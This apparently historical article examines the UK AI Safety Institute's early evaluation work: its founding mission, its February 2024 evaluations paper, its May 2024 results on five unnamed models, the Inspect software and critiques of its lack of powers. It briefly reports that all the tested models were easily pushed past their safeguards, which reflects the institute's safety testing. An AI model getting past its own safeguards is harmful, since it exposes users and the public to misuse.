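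On 2 November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the new institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The department gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The institute would also house the staff supporting an international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Bengio. It had already agreed partnerships with its American counterpart and the government of Singapore, but the department had not yet started recruiting its chief executive.

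AISI still had much to build. In its press release, the UK government described the taskforce as the first team in a G7 government "that can evaluate the risks of frontier AI models", but it also wrote that AISI would first have to "quickly put in place the processes and systems" to test new models before their launch. Both statements could be true, because people who know how to test a model may still lack the software, questions, access and routine to test one on a deadline.

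### What AISI published in February 2024

Two days before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce predicted that its demonstrations would be "the most compelling and nuanced presentations of frontier AI risks done by any government". By its own account, no other G7 government had a team that could do such work, so there was little to compare them with. The following February, AISI explained that the session had never been meant to present robust evaluations research. That is consistent with the prediction, since a presentation can be compelling and nuanced without being rigorous. But the taskforce had also promised that the summit would showcase the "initial results" of a "cutting-edge research programme", which would have led readers to expect more than illustrations.

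The AI Safety Institute (AISI) made its statement in a paper on its approach to evaluations, published on 9 February 2024, 100 days after the session. The paper is the main public source on what the taskforce showed. AISI introduced it as a summary of two demonstrations, on societal impacts and autonomous systems, but gave three case studies. The extra one is about misuse, and AISI described it as research done "in advance of the Summit", so the audience may not have seen its cyber-attack scores or microbiology results.

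The paper also makes it hard to separate the taskforce's work from the institute's. AISI wrote that it had run research projects before the summit and "showcased" the demonstrations there, although it did not exist until the following day. This is a common shorthand when an organisation changes its name, and the researchers were largely the same people. But AISI also wrote that it had built a team of two dozen researchers, with more than 165 years of combined experience, "since this Summit". By Hogarth's count, the taskforce already had 150 of those years on 30 October. A reader who relied on the paper would overestimate both what the institute had done by November 2023 and how much it grew in the next three months.

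AISI also left out most of the sample sizes and the names of most of the models. Some secrecy is justified in this kind of testing, but publishing, for example, the number of career recommendations the researchers collected would not have helped anyone cheat. Three months was long enough to write a short technical appendix, though AISI may have decided that its small team should prepare for the next models instead.

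According to the paper, AISI planned to combine automated questions and red-teaming with tests of agents and studies of uplift. For misuse, it would concentrate on chemistry, biology and cyber-attacks. DSIT's list in November had also included persuasion and large disinformation campaigns. AISI did not have the capacity to test every released model, so it would choose those most likely to be dangerous, based on the computing power used in training and how many people would be able to use the model.

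### The first published tests

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its first technical results in May 2024, from tests it had run in April on publicly available models. Its fourth progress report listed four areas: cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. AISI tested five LLMs from major developers and identified them by colour instead of name.

Several of the models answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several could solve simple hacking problems for high-school students but struggled with problems for university students. Two completed short tasks as agents, such as simple software engineering problems, but none managed longer tasks that needed more planning. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic methods of getting past their safeguards.

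These were not dramatic findings, but the tests were much better than those the taskforce had available for the summit.

| Method | Work done for the summit | Work published by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | 101 microbiology questions, with no human score | More than 600 questions on chemistry and biology, with a human comparison |
| Attacks on safeguards | Attacks on unnamed models, with Faculty | The same kinds of attack on five models |
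| Tests of agents | Demonstrations by ARC Evals and Apollo | Sets of software tasks and hacking problems |
| Measuring uplift | None | None |

The larger number of questions cut the margin of error on a score of 60% from about ten percentage points to about four. The human comparison mattered more, because it gave readers a way to interpret the score, which the taskforce's microbiology result had lacked. AISI had also kept the questions private, so the answers were less likely to be in the models' training data.

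The May results did not cover societal impacts, although the taskforce had presented them at Bletchley and AISI had made them one of its main subjects in February. Chris Summerfield had only just taken over that work, and studies of how people respond to AI need volunteers and ethical review, which AISI was still arranging in February. The delay was understandable, but critics who thought the government cared more about extreme risks than everyday harm saw the choice of subjects as further evidence.

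AISI also released Inspect, the software it used to run its tests, for anyone to use and change. In October 2023 the taskforce was still advertising for an engineer to build such tools. An evaluator gives Inspect a set of questions or tasks, a method of putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the same test on any model and records what happened, so AISI's staff did not have to start again for each new model. Researchers elsewhere could check how the test worked, and AISI could share the software without revealing its dangerous questions.

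By this measure, the government went from announcing an institute to publishing repeatable tests in just under seven months. That was quick for a new public body, but probably a little too late for the first new models of 2024, several of which came out before May. AISI now dates its work from earlier, and wrote in its 2025 report on trends that it had evaluated frontier models "since November 2023". This may refer to unpublished early trials, but November 2023 is also the month it got its name, and in February 2024 it still described building an evaluation process as its "first milestone".

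The staff grew more steadily. The number of technical researchers rose from 23 in February to more than 30 in May, when AISI announced a San Francisco office and, by its own account, made Jade Leung its chief technology officer. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, at least five times the research team of October 2023, although the later figure may include engineers whom the taskforce would not have counted. Senior people also became easier to attract. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit doubted whether Hogarth could ever attract a researcher of Geoffrey Irving's standing. Irving joined about seven months later.

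### Objections to testing without powers

In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised objections to AISI that more staff and better software did not resolve. It argued that testing a model by itself cannot establish that it is safe, because harm also depends on who uses the model and for what. It also objected that AISI relied on companies' goodwill for access and had no power to act on what it found. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to become part of a wider system of regulation.

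The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had already conceded much of this in February, when it wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive, that it did not aim to call any system "safe", and that it was a "supplementary layer of oversight" and not a regulator. It also warned companies that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback. These statements are a good defence against the charge of claiming too much, but they don't make up for the institute's lack of power, because even an accurate warning is useless if a company can ignore it.

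The argument about context is stronger for some risks than for others. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would be a problem in almost any product, so testing the model alone would be useful. The setting matters much more for biased career advice. A school that used an LLM to advise its pupils might tell it nothing about their parents, or have a teacher check every answer. Testing the model alone would not show whether a school had taken either precaution.

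The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's best argument for starting without legal powers was that governments had to understand AI better than they did in 2023 to regulate it well. The department expected AISI's research to inform later rules. This order was reasonable when the government had perhaps 20 people who could test a model, since a law requiring companies to submit models would have been of little use without enough staff to examine them. The argument is weaker in 2026, because AISI has the staff but still needs the companies' permission.
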